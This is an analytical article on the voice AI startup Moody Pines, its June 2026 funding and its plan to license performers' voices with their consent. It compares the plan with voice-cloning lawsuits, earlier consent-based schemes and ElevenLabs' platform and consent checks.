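# Moody Pines and artist-controlled voice AI: the June 2026 funding and the case for licensed voices

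## The June 2026 announcement and the company behind it

Moody Pines is a young voice AI company. It is developing text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into spoken audio, and works with recordings that performers have knowingly licensed to it. Its founder, Monika Podsiadło, previously led applied text-to-speech research at Google. In June 2026, the Polish outlet XYZ reported in *Inside Moody Pines' bet on controlled AI voices* that the company had raised money from two US venture capital funds, SignalFire and Race Capital, and from the Polish fund S20.

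Most people know text-to-speech from satnavs, phone menus and screen readers. XYZ's article about Moody Pines also uses it, through an audio player from ElevenLabs, a far larger voice company with Polish founders. The same kind of software can produce a voice clone, a synthetic voice that sounds like one identifiable person. Making a clone requires recordings of that person, so someone has to settle whether the person agreed, which uses the agreement covers and who gets paid. Moody Pines wants to settle these questions with a voice licence, a contract in which a person permits stated uses of their recordings or voice clone for a stated time and price. For example, an actor might allow a carmaker to use her clone for navigation prompts for three years but refuse any use in advertising or politics.

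It is unclear whether a company that gives performers this much say can also make voices good enough to compete with the big platforms. The three funds that invested in June think the possibility is worth some money.

### What XYZ reported

Almost everything public about Moody Pines comes from that one article, and most of the substance comes from two people with a stake in the company, Podsiadło and Bartłomiej Gola, a co-founder of S20. XYZ quoted no customers or performers who work with the company.

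Podsiadło said the company operates in Los Angeles and New York and is starting projects in Warsaw, where it plans to put its technology hub. She said it had onboarded "several dozen voices" since January 2026 and was steadily adding more, limited mainly by the size of its team. Several dozen voices in under six months is perhaps ten a month, but "onboarded" could mean a signed contract, a finished set of recordings or a working clone, which take very different amounts of work.

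XYZ did not report how much the company raised, its valuation, which fund led the investment or when the deal closed. The amount would give some idea of how long a small team can pay actors and engineers before it needs customers. The lead investor usually negotiates the terms and does much of the checking, so knowing its name would give us some idea of who had examined the technology closely. Without a closing date, outsiders can't tell whether the several dozen voices came before the money or because of it. The three funds may also have invested separately, since the article says only that the company secured funding from all three.

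The article appears to date from June 2026, and mid-June is the best guess. It places a speech by an ElevenLabs co-founder at Warsaw's Grand Theatre "a few days ago", and ElevenLabs' *Warsaw Homecoming* dates that event to 1 June 2026, which on its own would suggest the first week of June. XYZ's weekly news briefings suggest a later date. *Poland Unpacked week 25* (Nawacki and Kulbacki, 2026) covered 8–14 June without mentioning Moody Pines, while *Poland Unpacked week 26* (Grzegorczyk and colleagues, 2026) listed the funding among the startup news of 15–21 June. The investment itself may have been made before the article was published.

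Grzegorczyk and colleagues also called Moody Pines a Polish startup. The description fits one of its investors and its planned hub, but most of the work Podsiadło described takes place in the United States. XYZ did not report where the company has its legal seat, which matters because the business runs on contracts with performers and the seat can affect which country's law applies to those contracts.

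### Two lines of business and a plan for a marketplace

In the article, "model" often means a business model in which performers license their voices and keep control of how they are used. Readers who take it to mean trained software will think the company is further along than it is. "Artists" and "creators" seem to mean mainly voice actors. The only contributors XYZ described in more detail are members of actors' associations. It did not name the associations, and an actor's membership is not an endorsement by the association.

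The company is developing two lines of business in parallel. The first is building voice corpora for AI labs. A voice corpus is a collection of recordings and transcripts used to train speech models. A speech model learns from many pairs of text and audio how spelling maps to sound, and how pitch, pace and stress change across a sentence. Podsiadło said that Moody Pines does not take recordings from the internet, such as podcasts or open audio libraries, because she thinks the practice raises ethical concerns. The company gets its recordings directly from performers, who know they will be used for training and license them on specific terms. The article does not name any lab that has bought a corpus.

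Other companies already do this kind of work, and their practice gives a rough idea of what it involves. Besimple AI supplies audio data to leading AI labs, and its job advertisement *Strategic Projects Lead* sets out the steps:

- turn a customer's vague request into a written specification with acceptance criteria;
- run a pilot to test audio quality, cost and speed;
- find contributors with the right language, accent or recording device;
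- have reviewers check the recordings, and track how many they reject or send back;
- deliver the finished dataset.

Much of this work is organising people. If the work at Moody Pines is similar, that would help explain why Podsiadło named her team's size as the bottleneck.

Some suppliers skip the recording stage. In a casting notice, *Voice Actor's Portfolio Finished Recordings*, the data marketplace Defined.ai asked voice actors for recordings they had already made and still owned. It offered to pay for a non-exclusive right to sublicense them to clients who were building synthetic voices and wanted a large amount of emotive, expressive speech. So Moody Pines is not alone in paying actors for training data with their consent, but it could differ in how much the actor decides afterwards. In a sublicensing deal, the actor agrees terms with the marketplace, which then makes its own agreement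 with the buyer. Podsiadło plans to have the actor settle the licence terms, the scope of use and the commercial setting. Outsiders cannot judge how well the company's contracts secure this, because XYZ did not quote any of them.

The second line is the company's own voice technology, made up of infrastructure, tools, and speech models for particular uses. XYZ described it as being in a "pre-deployment phase", which means customers were not yet using it. The article contains no test results, prices, or examples of the intended uses.

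An actor whose recordings go into a corpus becomes one speaker among many in a lab's training data, and listeners may never hear anything they would recognise as that actor. With a voice clone, the recognisable voice is the product, so an actor could reasonably agree to one of these two lines of work and refuse the other.

The lines may also support each other. Software that copies a voice from little material usually starts with a base model, a speech model trained on many speakers, and adapts it to the one voice. A company that avoids scraped recordings needs a licensed source of many speakers, and its own corpora would be the obvious candidate. But several dozen voices is not many for this purpose, and it is unclear whether Moody Pines trains its own base model or adapts somebody else's. If it adapts somebody else's, its rule about recordings would cover only those used for the adaptation,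 and the speakers whose recordings trained the base model might never have agreed to anything.

In the longer term, Podsiadło wants to open a voice marketplace, a website where buyers choose a voice and its owner gets paid for the use. She calls it an "Airbnb for voices". Artists would manage their own profiles, set the licensing terms, and accept or reject each proposal, as an Airbnb host can with a booking request. People use Airbnb because it has somewhere to stay in nearly every town. A voice marketplace would need similar breadth, because buyers will want a particular age, accent, language and manner, and a catalogue of several dozen voices will often have nobody who fits. XYZ gave no launch date.

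### Monika Podsiadło

The founder's career is the best public evidence in the company's favour, and unlike the technology, it can be checked. XYZ's article mentions only her long experience in voice AI, in her studies and at work, and doesn't name an employer. One Voice Conference, an event attended by voiceover artists, introduced her as a Tech Lead Manager at Google who led its applied text-to-speech research and had more than ten years in the field. Her team there worked on prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech), few-shot learning (getting results from a small number of examples) and cross-lingual modelling (applying what a system has learned in one language to another), all of which matter for Moody Pines.

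The same biography, written for voiceover artists, described TTS as one of the biggest technologies disrupting their industry. So Podsiadło was explaining the technology to the people it threatened while she was still building it for Google. Her company now gets its recordings from actors.

Monika Podsiadło's Google Research page lists three of her papers. One, from 2018, is about how much recorded speech a good synthetic voice needs, which is close to her company's central technical bet.

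Another paper reports a study of blind and partially sighted people, who use synthetic voices more heavily than anyone else. A third of the requests that Google's text-to-speech handled on the device itself came from TalkBack, the Android screen reader, yet developers had made little effort to tune voices for its users. The researchers ran 14 focus groups in three countries, in which 90 participants judged 95 candidate voices. They found that this group used the voices in distinctive ways and wanted different things from them than sighted people did. This finding bears on Podsiadło's remark to XYZ that a voice should fulfil "a defined function". If the best voice depends on the listener and the task, a ranking by general naturalness will miss part of what makes a voice good, and there is a reason for a firm to make specialised voices.

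The remaining paper deals with foreign words, which are common in navigation, news and social media. A typical system of the time took its pronunciations from a dictionary or from a grapheme-to-phoneme model, a program that predicts sounds from spelling. Both covered the sounds of only one language, so the system pronounced foreign names badly. Podsiadło and her co-authors built a neural network that works out how to pronounce a foreign word using the sounds the voice already has. This method doesn't enlarge the voice database or require annotating large amounts of new data, and the system can be small enough for a device with little memory.

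Like the 2018 paper, this research is about getting more out of existing recordings, which a company that licenses every minute of its audio needs to do well. But Podsiadło did the work with colleagues and computers at Google, so it is good evidence that she understands the problem but weaker evidence that an understaffed team can solve it.

### The investors and their reasons

Of the three funds, only S20 told XYZ why it invested. S20 invests at pre-seed, the earliest stage of outside investment, usually before there is a finished product. Gola said the founder's abilities matter most at that point because the product and business model are still taking shape. His main reason for investing was Podsiadło herself, who has a technical and academic background in a demanding field.

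His second reason was the growing market for voice interfaces in cars, media, consumer electronics and digital services. Gola expects many specialised companies to do well alongside leaders such as ElevenLabs. He also valued the company's international reach. About half of S20's 17 portfolio companies have international founders or are businesses that Poles built abroad, and Gola thinks it is hard to earn above-average returns from firms that serve only a local market. He wants portfolio companies to attract American and Western European investors at later stages, and Moody Pines already has two American funds among its investors.

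Performers' rights play little part in this reasoning. Gola mentioned the company's approach to data only as one of the things that should make its technology stand out. He described the technical premise as making high-quality voice clones from a relatively small number of recordings, with more accurate emotion and more natural speech patterns. He added that these remain "technological assumptions" at the pre-seed stage, and that the company might not deliver all of them as planned. Investors have reason to praise the companies they fund, so this admission deserves more weight than the praise around it. As of June 2026, Moody Pines still hoped to show that it could make good clones from little data.

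S20 is a small, recent fund. Its founders came from SpeedUp Venture Capital Group, according to Superscout, an investor database. Compabase's *FUND S20 Management S.K.A* lists an S20 management company registered in Poznań in June 2024, while Superscout's *S20 Fund* gives 2025 as the founding year. The fund may have started investing the year after the company was registered. Both databases list its usual investment as €100,000 to €500,000.

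That range doesn't indicate the size of the Moody Pines deal, because it covers only what S20 normally puts in, and other investors can add any amount. Tech.eu's *S20 Fund* lists the fund as a participant in two 2025 rounds of very different sizes: €18 million for Peec AI, a German company that works on AI-powered search, and €732,000 for Paymove, a Polish payments company. The nearest comparison by stage is probably the pre-seed round of the Polish company Defguard, for which Tech.eu's *S20 Team* gives a total of €1.2 million. But that is only one deal, and the two US funds among Moody Pines's backers could push its total well above that. Moody Pines appears in neither Tech.eu profile, but its absence means little because together they cover only four companies, all with deals from 2025.

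Backing a company that works mostly abroad was not unusual for a Polish fund in 2026. Dmytro Golournyi, an investment manager at PFR Ventures, told XYZ that Polish venture funds had completed 26 international transactions in the first quarter, worth about €55 million in total. That was more than in all of 2022. The average was a little over €2 million per transaction, across companies at all stages.

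The article quotes nobody from SignalFire or Race Capital, so we can only guess at their reasons for investing. Race Capital had invested in synthetic voices before. It joined a $21 million funding round for PlayAI, a Palo Alto company whose technology clones voices across languages and accents, according to Music Business Worldwide's *PlayAI snags $21m in funding to launch AI voice-cloning platform*. Kindred Ventures and 500 Global led that round, and Race Capital had a smaller role. AIM Research's *Voice Is the Most Human Medium* traces PlayAI to a 2016 text-to-speech extension for Chrome and names its founders as Hammad Syed and Mahmoud Felfel, a former WhatsApp engineer.

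Before Race Capital backed Moody Pines, it backed PlayAI, whose stated aim was to make conversation with machines feel natural and "human-like". Podsiadło, the founder of Moody Pines, thinks human-likeness is the wrong measure. Podsiadło told XYZ that a voice succeeds when it is the voice of an actual human, and that sounding like one is not enough. Race Capital's investment in Moody Pines is therefore poor evidence that the fund prefers voices that performers control.

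## The case for tying a synthetic voice to the person it comes from

Podsiadło distinguishes between "sounding like a human" and "being the voice of a human." A good voice clone does both, but a synthetic voice can also sound perfectly natural when nobody can tell whose it is. Podsiadło told XYZ that the industry mainly measures success by how faithfully a system reproduces human speech. A system can do well on that measure with no creator behind the voice, or with a real person behind it who never agreed or never got paid. She wants each synthetic voice to have an identifiable person attached, who decides which uses to allow.

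The argument for this has three steps:

1. A voice identifies a person. This is a factual claim about what listeners hear.
2. Anyone who copies a voice without consent takes work from its owner and puts the owner's reputation at risk. This is a moral claim, though part of the harm is financial.
3. A named, willing speaker gives the buyer clear rights and better recordings. This is a commercial claim.

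The moral claim could hold even if the commercial one failed. If buyers turned out not to care who owns a voice, copying an actor's voice without her permission would still wrong her, but Moody Pines would struggle to make money from licensed voices.

### Bev Standing and Jarosław Łukomski

In 2018 the Canadian voice actor Bev Standing took a job reading thousands of English sentences for a Chinese government research organisation, according to Goodmans' *TikTok Allegedly Used Canadian’s Voice for Narration Feature Without Permission*. Thalen reported in *TikTok settles lawsuit with voice actress* that the client was the Institute of Acoustics and that Standing understood the recordings were for translations. In December 2020 TikTok released a text-to-speech feature that reads users' captions aloud over their videos. Standing said the voice was hers. Alnajar, a student at Osgoode Hall Law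 School, wrote that nobody had asked her about this use or paid her for it.

Standing sued in May 2021. She wanted TikTok to remove her voice and delete the file behind it, and she asked for $150,000 per copyright infringement, according to *TikTok Voiceover* (2021), an article on the trade site Voicebot. TikTok changed the voice that month and settled in September on terms that are not public.

Standing had no objection to synthetic speech as such. She told the BBC that her voice is her product and that she wouldn't have minded TikTok using it if the company had paid her. But she was upset to realise that "you could get me to say anything you want", a remark quoted in Input's *TikTok is being sued by the voice of its viral text-to-speech feature*. She also feared for her business. She records for industrial and commercial clients, some of whom may not want a voice that millions know from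 joke videos, especially crude ones.

Standing agreed to the recording session, and the dispute was about what happened to the recordings afterwards. Her contract with the institute isn't public, so we can't tell which later uses it allowed. Other actors describe the same pattern. Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege in a lawsuit that the AI company Lovo sold clones made from samples they had supplied for research and internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Voice actors sue AI company over alleged unauthorized voice clones*. In Poland, the creators' coalition Koalicja Twórców objects to contracts for ordinary productions that give the producer very broad rights to reuse actors' voices with AI. It says the actors often don't really understand what they are agreeing to. So the case for tied voices depends on performers understanding what they permit when they sign, which is presumably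 why Podsiadło stresses that her contributors supply their recordings "knowingly".

Jarosław Łukomski is one of Poland's best-known film lektors, the narrators who read a translation over the dialogue of foreign films. JFC Polska advertised its household sewage treatment systems with a synthetic voice that sounded like his, without a contract or his knowledge. Łukomski said he felt as if someone had broken into his home and plundered it, and that the company's defence amounted to pointing out that the door was open.

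On 13 November 2026 a Warsaw court ruled in Łukomski's favour. It was the first Polish judgment on the use of AI to steal a voice, according to Gazeta.pl's *Pierwszy w Polsce pozew o kradzież głosu przy użyciu AI*, and it is not yet final. The court ordered JFC to take down the adverts, publish apologies and pay Łukomski 30,000 zł for the harm to him plus 17,280 zł in compensation, according to Rzeczpospolita's *47 tys. zł dla lektora za głos sklonowany przez AI* (2026). The total, about €11,000, is less than a third of what he had asked for.

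### How well the moral argument holds up

The Warsaw judge described the voice as a tool for identifying Łukomski, almost word for word the first step of the argument. In her view, the main wrong in such cases is producing statements that the person never made and that listeners may take as genuine, more than the imitation itself. It made no difference whether the statements were flattering. She also rejected his lawyers' argument that he had an especially recognisable "premium" voice, answering that the law protects a voice however well known its owner is, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Głos znanego lektora w reklamie oczyszczalni ścieków* (2026). This greatly helps the case for tied voices, because most voice actors are not famous.

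The origin of the voice in the adverts is less clear. The JFC employee who made them testified that he picked a voice from ElevenLabs' library and modified it. If so, he may never have used a recording of Łukomski. A court-appointed expert still found that an average listener would consider the two voices deceptively similar.

In a similar case in Germany, a YouTuber used an AI tool to generate a "heroic sounding voice" for two videos that criticised the government, according to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*. The voice closely resembled that of Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German, and several commenters recognised him. CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2024, updated 2026) reports that Lehmann won his case in August 2025.

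These two cases make Podsiadło's worry about voices with no creator look more serious. Listeners may hear a particular person even in a voice that belongs to nobody, and the buyer can't easily find out beforehand who that will be. Such a voice may therefore be less safe for the buyer than it seems, even though it has no owner to object.

Naming the speaker only partly solves this. In The Pro Audio Suite's *The Battle for Your Voice* (2025), Cissy Jones, an American voice actor who sits on the board of the National Association of Voice Actors, recalled that Bette Midler refused to do a car advert, the advertiser hired somebody who could sound like her, and Midler sued successfully. The imitator was a real person who had willingly taken the job, but Midler still had a grievance. An actor who licenses her natural voice through Moody Pines could also sound like someone else by chance. Her licence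 would show that nobody had copied the other person's recordings, but it wouldn't stop listeners from confusing the two.

The clearest example of a copy taking work from an actor is probably the case of Craig Schmitman, a Californian who had recorded promotional videos for Aero Cosmetics. The company wanted more recordings but couldn't reach him, so an employee used AI to adapt an old one. Aero says this happened without its knowledge, and in September 2025 it asked a federal court in Texas to declare that it had not violated his rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Company Defends AI Voice-Over in New Lawsuit Against Voice Actor* (2025). The lost work is easy to identify here because the company had wanted Schmitman himself for the job. Losses are usually harder to establish. Standing said she feared for her business, and the Warsaw court awarded Łukomski less than he wanted partly because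 it doubted how he had valued his losses.

### What a named speaker offers a buyer

Jones also found her voice on several websites that were charging for access to it. She asked the companies to remove it, and they told her that she didn't own her voice. "They were right," she said. She and another actor, Larissa Gallagher, then co-founded a company to train a base model without scraped recordings. They say businesses come to them asking for documented consent and contracts that go back to the original recordings.

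Mike Pelczynski, chief strategy and impact officer at Voice-Swap, which licenses the voices of singers and other performers, gave a similar account in an interview published in *Building AI for Music Without Breaking Trust* (Nickels, 2026). He said that clear ownership had let the company sell to advertisers as well as musicians, and that some clients had switched from other AI companies because they felt more comfortable with how Voice-Swap works.

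Jones, Gallagher and Pelczynski all sell what they are praising, so the Łukomski ruling is useful as evidence from outside the trade. JFC lost even though it had used another company's software, and Łukomski's lawyer concluded that businesses cannot escape responsibility by pointing to an external tool. But €11,000 and legal costs are a modest sum for a company that advertises a lot, and most actors will never sue. The apologies may bother JFC more, since it has to keep one on its Facebook profile for 45 days. A small advertiser in a hurry might not pay to avoid these penalties, though a company with a careful legal department would pay something.

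The claim about better recordings has some support in how Replica Studios, an AI voice company that works with game developers, made its clones. *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how Andy Magee, an actor from Northern Ireland, recorded separate sets of lines for each character's moods, such as happy, sad or in the heat of battle. He read about 7,000 words per mood and recorded several hours of audio in total. Nobody can scrape a set like that from podcasts, because an actor has to perform it to order.

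But this is an argument for hiring actors, and it has little to do with letting them control how their recordings are used afterward. Standing was also a professional who read a prepared script for pay. Her recordings were good enough for one of the world's most popular apps, and her lack of consent to that use didn't affect their quality. A buyer who cares only about sound could pay an actor once for all the rights and get the same audio.

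Moody Pines's corpus sales could also conflict with Podsiadło's principle. The company's own clones would fit it, but a lab that buys a corpus could use it to produce a voice that belongs to none of the actors in it, which is the kind of unattached voice she says she wants to avoid. The actors would have agreed to the training and been paid for it, so the moral complaint about copying wouldn't apply, but the finished voice would only be "sounding like a human".

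### How the "Airbnb for voices" might work

Podsiadło has described the planned marketplace in only a couple of sentences, so most of how it would work is still open. An actor in Warsaw might set up a profile with samples of her clone and a list of her languages. She rules out politics and gambling, limits adverts to one year, and sets a price for each kind of use. A museum sends a proposal for an audio guide that will run for two years. She looks at who is asking and what for, and accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the museum types in its text and the clone reads it.

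The museum could show her the whole script before she decides. A carmaker that wants a voice for its in-car assistant could not, because the assistant makes up its sentences as it goes. In that case she can approve the product and rule out certain subjects, but she can't approve the words. Standing's complaint was precisely that strangers could make her say anything, and a right to accept or refuse proposals would answer it much better for a fixed script than for an assistant. (Whether anyone can enforce the subject limits is a further problem.)

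Letting artists refuse requests also slows the buyer down. Travellers often book a room weeks ahead, but a video editor may want a voice this afternoon and won't wait for an actor to check her messages. Artists could approve some kinds of request in advance, but the more they approve this way, the more the marketplace resembles an ordinary voice library with a longer list of rules.

Bargaining power is a harder problem. A host of The Pro Audio Suite described a friend who narrates an international reality show. The producers worsened the contract year after year, and the narrator kept signing because the job was worth having. Eventually they wanted the narrator only for the lines that AI couldn't get right, and said the old contracts allowed them to use AI for the rest. The story is second-hand and names no one, but it is easy to believe. The narrator was free to refuse every year. An artist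 who sets her own terms on a website is also free to refuse, but she may be competing on price with everyone else in the catalogue.

Partly for this reason, Jones and Gallagher take a different approach. They say they are not building a marketplace, and they want a performer's agent to negotiate a replica contract like one for any other job. Podsiadło has the artist define the terms "independently", and the role of agents or unions is unclear. Her company's work with members of actors' associations could be a start if the associations ever negotiate minimum terms.

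### Earlier schemes built on consent

Several companies have already let performers license their voices, and nearly all describe themselves in similar terms, so it is more useful to compare what each lets the performer decide. Voice123 promises to be ethical, Moises called its service "artist-centric", and the president of the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA praised the union's deal with Replica as "AI being done right". Replica's chief executive, Shreyas Nivas, said that everyone in the business claims to have ethics in mind but most companies don't live up to it.

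In all four schemes, performers choose whether to take part. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Replica, announced in January 2024, also gave them some control over how long their voices could be used. It allowed game studios to create and license replicas of union members' voices, and performers could opt out of perpetual use. Nivas said Replica licensed characters for a set period. During that period, performers had much less control over what their clones said, because a paying subscriber could have a clone speak almost any text that Replica's guidelines allowed.

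Moises, a music software company, opened its Voice Studio in 2023 with 11 professional singers. Producers paid a one-time fee and could then turn their own singing into that singer's voice, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After raising over $10m, Moises unveils AI-powered ‘Voice Studio’*. The singers chose to join the library, but the launch report mentions no right to turn down a producer or a song. One suggested use was to make demos quickly and hire a vocalist later, which benefits singers only if producers do hire one.

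Voice-Swap gives artists the most ownership. They own their voice models and can use them on other companies' platforms, including competitors', through a software connection to Voice-Swap. They earn royalties even when a subscriber is only trying out ideas. The company also acts as their rights agency and helps them pursue misuse elsewhere. One country star's team wanted a private text-to-speech model to produce the hundreds of radio spots the singer has to record. Such a model would be a tied voice in Podsiadło's sense, used mainly by its owner.

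The closest thing to her marketplace is Voice123, which has been in the voiceover business since 2003. Clients hire actors through their profiles on the site, and actors can now add a text-to-speech voice to those profiles. The company promises that actors will "always own and control" that voice. It doesn't explain in its announcement what control means in practice, such as whether an actor approves each job.

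There is little evidence about how these schemes have fared. O'Brien wrote only a month after the Replica deal, when Magee was pleased with it. Magee had made several replicas and said the experience had led to ordinary acting work, including a part in the strategy game *Godsworn*. His account does not show how other actors did or how long the work lasted. Moises had 11 singers at launch, but that number does not measure later demand, and Voice123's announcement contains no figures for actors or sales.

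Voice-Swap is the best available precedent. In February 2026, when the company was almost three years old, Pelczynski said it had started to see the benefits of its approach only in the previous six to nine months. A company with this model can therefore survive, but by his account the benefits took about two years to arrive, and Moody Pines should probably expect a similar wait. Pelczynski gave no revenue figures, and he admitted that "no one's bulletproof" if the large platforms strike deals with big rights holders on murkier terms.

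Very little in Moody Pines's plan is new. Replica had consent and time limits, Voice-Swap had artist ownership and its own base model, and Voice123 had the profiles and the clients. The plan does seem to go beyond Replica and Moises by giving artists the right to refuse each proposed use, on terms they have written themselves, though Voice123 may already offer something close to this. If Moody Pines can make that right work for speech, and quickly enough for buyers, it will give voice actors something that most earlier schemes did not clearly promise.

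## The case for large voice platforms, and the room left for specialists

Many buyers of synthetic speech don't care whose voice they get. An insurer may want its phone line to answer in Polish, Ukrainian and English by the end of the month. A charity may need a training video narrated again whenever somebody edits the script. For these buyers, an artist's right to refuse a proposal mostly causes delay. They want a pleasant voice quickly and cheaply, and large platforms are good at supplying one. The main example is ElevenLabs, which Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded in 2022.

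### Why one large model helps every voice

A base speech model learns once, from many speakers, how people ask questions, tell jokes and pronounce names. If a company trained a separate model for each performer, every model would have to learn these things from scratch. Staniszewski explained ElevenLabs' base model in *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

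ElevenLabs' model generates speech from two inputs, the text and a representation of the voice. It uses the context of the text to determine the delivery. "What a wonderful day" should sound cheerful, for example, unless the narrator then says it was meant sarcastically. ElevenLabs didn't specify which characteristics of the voice to represent, such as the speaker's sex or age. During training, the model learned which ones to keep.

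With this design, an actor's clone can sound sarcastic even if the actor never recorded a sarcastic line, because the model has learned sarcasm from other speakers. The same should hold for languages. No actor can record every emotion in dozens of languages, so the model has to learn the rest from other people, and a more varied set of speakers can fill more of the gaps.

ElevenLabs released its current model, Eleven v4, on 28 September 2026. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) say in *Eleven v4* that it supports more than 90 languages and that a voice recorded in one of them can speak any other with a native accent while still sounding like the same person. Users can describe the delivery they want in plain words, or insert a laugh or an angry French accent at a particular point. The model ranked first on the benchmark site Artificial Analysis, and the founders cite blind tests in which about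 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models. These results are good evidence that people like how v4 sounds, but weaker evidence of how closely it copies one particular person, which matters more to someone paying for a licensed voice.

The claim about accents also needs some caution. ElevenLabs' customer guide, *Professional Voice Cloning*, still warns that a clone made from English recordings will "very likely" have an English accent in Spanish. The warning may be left over from older models, since the guide also lists v4's languages.

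Cost is the next advantage. Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* compares the two kinds of clone that ElevenLabs sells. An instant clone needs about a minute of audio and no further training, so it is ready in moments. A professional clone needs between 30 minutes and three hours of audio, and ElevenLabs then spends roughly three to six hours fine-tuning a model on it. Once the company has paid for its base model, another instant clone must cost it very little. People whom no marketplace would list can therefore have one too, such as someone who is losing her voice to illness and needs a clone for her own use.

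A large platform can also spread each improvement across all its customers. ElevenLabs (2026) says that better models reach them immediately and that feedback from real use helps to refine the next version. Its conversational agents, which talk to callers on behalf of businesses, handle more than 15 million conversations a week. Moody Pines was still in its pre-deployment phase in June and had no such feedback to learn from. (For professional clones the improvement is not always automatic, because the owner may have to start the fine-tuning again when a new model arrives.)

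A company could in principle achieve this breadth with permission, by licensing speech from thousands of people in 90 languages. But that would be slow and expensive, and a company that trains on public recordings avoids most of the expense, whether or not the law allows it. The technical case for breadth is strong, and it puts a company with Moody Pines's rules at a disadvantage.

### How far ahead ElevenLabs is

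On 17 June 2026, the same week that XYZ's news briefing listed the Moody Pines funding, Poland's state development bank BGK announced an $11 million investment in ElevenLabs. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that the bank invested through its investment company, Vinci, mainly to help set up AI Lab Poland, a national centre for AI researchers, developers and investors. Greenberg Traurig (2026), the law firm that advised Vinci, said Vinci was the first Polish institution to invest in ElevenLabs, which was valued at $11 billion.

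BGK didn't disclose its stake, but $11 million at that valuation would buy about 0.1% of the company, and ElevenLabs hardly needed the money. The lab could matter more to Moody Pines, which plans to put its own technology hub in Warsaw. The lab is meant to support Polish AI start-ups, so it might help Podsiadło find engineers and partners, though the engineers may prefer to work for ElevenLabs.

ElevenLabs' valuation doubled to $22 billion in September, when investors bought $300 million of shares from its employees. The money went to the employees, so the price shows what investors thought the company was worth, but the sale didn't add to its research budget.

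The latest figures come from a Bloomberg report of 25 November, relayed in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new round would start in early 2027 and value ElevenLabs at $33 billion. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions and contracts, had reached $700 million, up from the $600 million the company reported in September. The $700 million figure and the news of the talks come from unnamed people, ElevenLabs declined to comment, and early talks can fail. Even so, Moody Pines is competing with a company that has over 400 employees and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

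### Voices that belong to nobody

Some buyers have good reasons to want a synthetic voice with no identifiable person behind it, which Podsiadło wants to avoid. ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool generates several voices from a typed description, such as a young American man with a casual tone. Course Coach's *Clone Your Voice with ElevenLabs*, a lesson for people who make online courses, recommends the tool for creating a consistent "brand voice".

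A bank might want to keep the same voice for 20 years. If the voice belongs to an actor, she may raise her price, refuse to renew or license it to a rival when the contract ends. A designed voice avoids these risks. A developer could also blend features from several speakers until listeners recognise none of them. That might suit a hospital's appointment line or a game with a hundred minor characters who each speak one sentence, and few performers would want their names attached to such work.

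Still, designing a new voice doesn't settle whether the people whose recordings trained the model agreed or got paid. The new voice might also resemble a real person's, as in the Łukomski case. For a hospital appointment line, though, both problems seem manageable. If the speakers had licensed their recordings and the developer had checked the new voice against well-known ones, it is hard to see who would be wronged.

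### Consent at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs has a strict check for professional clones and a weak one for its other kind. Customers can make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if someone else agrees to be cloned. They have to record some short lines, which ElevenLabs compares with the uploaded samples. An actor who wants a studio to use her clone must make it in her own account and share it through a private link. A company that has only old recordings, like the ones Bev Standing made in 2018, should fail this check without the speaker's help.

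The same company could probably make an instant clone. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* requires the user to upload at least ten seconds of audio and confirm having "the right and consent" to clone the voice. A false confirmation breaks the terms of service, but the procedure doesn't require the speaker to take part. ElevenLabs says it can trace any audio back to the user who generated it, which helps mainly after someone has noticed the harm. It also blocks the cloning of celebrities and other "high risk voices", according to a passage of its safety policy archived by ConductAtlas (2026), but most voice actors are not celebrities.

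Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined products from six companies, including ElevenLabs, and found that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It urged companies to add a technical way of confirming the speaker's consent, which ticking a box doesn't provide. Speechify, another of the six, is introducing a stricter system. According to its *Voice cloning consent*, software developers who create clones through its service will need a recording of the speaker reading a phrase that Speechify has issued, and Speechify will check the recording against both the phrase and the cloned voice. So a large platform can verify consent for every clone, and Moody Pines can't count on consent checks remaining an advantage.

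ElevenLabs also pays people for their voices. Its website advertises a catalogue of more than 17,500 voices, and buyers can use many of them without negotiating. Only professional clones can earn money in the library, according to Sacra's *ElevenLabs voice marketplace moat*, so people who earn from it should have passed the stricter check. But they have limited control over how buyers use their voices. In answers for voice actors that Voice123 hosted in May 2025, ElevenLabs said that owners couldn't block particular brands or whole categories such as advertisements. The company may have changed this since.

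Famous people get better terms on ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace. *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* describes how a company picks a voice and submits the format, purpose and audience of its project. The rights holder considers each request and can refuse. If they agree, the two sides sign a licence that should set the uses, territory and duration. The catalogue includes Michael Caine and the estates of John Wayne and Judy Garland.

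This is very close to Podsiadło's "Airbnb for voices", except that the person deciding is often not the person who spoke. Estates decide for the dead, and the toy company Hasbro licenses the voices of Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* points out that working actors may now compete with licensed celebrity voices for some jobs. Caine says the aim is to amplify voices, not replace them, but an advertiser that uses a clone of John Wayne's voice has one less part for a living narrator.

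### Where Moody Pines still differs

ElevenLabs already offers consent and payment, and it lets some rights holders approve each use. Moody Pines differs from it in degree, most clearly in who can refuse a use. Michael Caine can turn down a casino advert, but an ordinary narrator in the ElevenLabs library couldn't, at least in May 2025. Podsiadło would give every artist on her marketplace the right to refuse.

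ElevenLabs may have a commercial reason for reserving this right for the famous. It warns that approval on the Iconic Marketplace can take several weeks or longer in complicated cases. A client who wants Caine will wait because he has no substitute, but one who wants a warm, middle-aged British voice can choose another from the library the same afternoon.

The companies also differ over training data. ElevenLabs' checks protect the person whose voice a customer clones, but not the many speakers whose recordings trained the base model. Notes from Poland mentions that audiobook narrators have accused ElevenLabs of exploiting their work. Moody Pines promises to avoid the alleged practice by using only recordings that performers have licensed for training. That promise would be worth less if Moody Pines turned out to adapt another company's base model.

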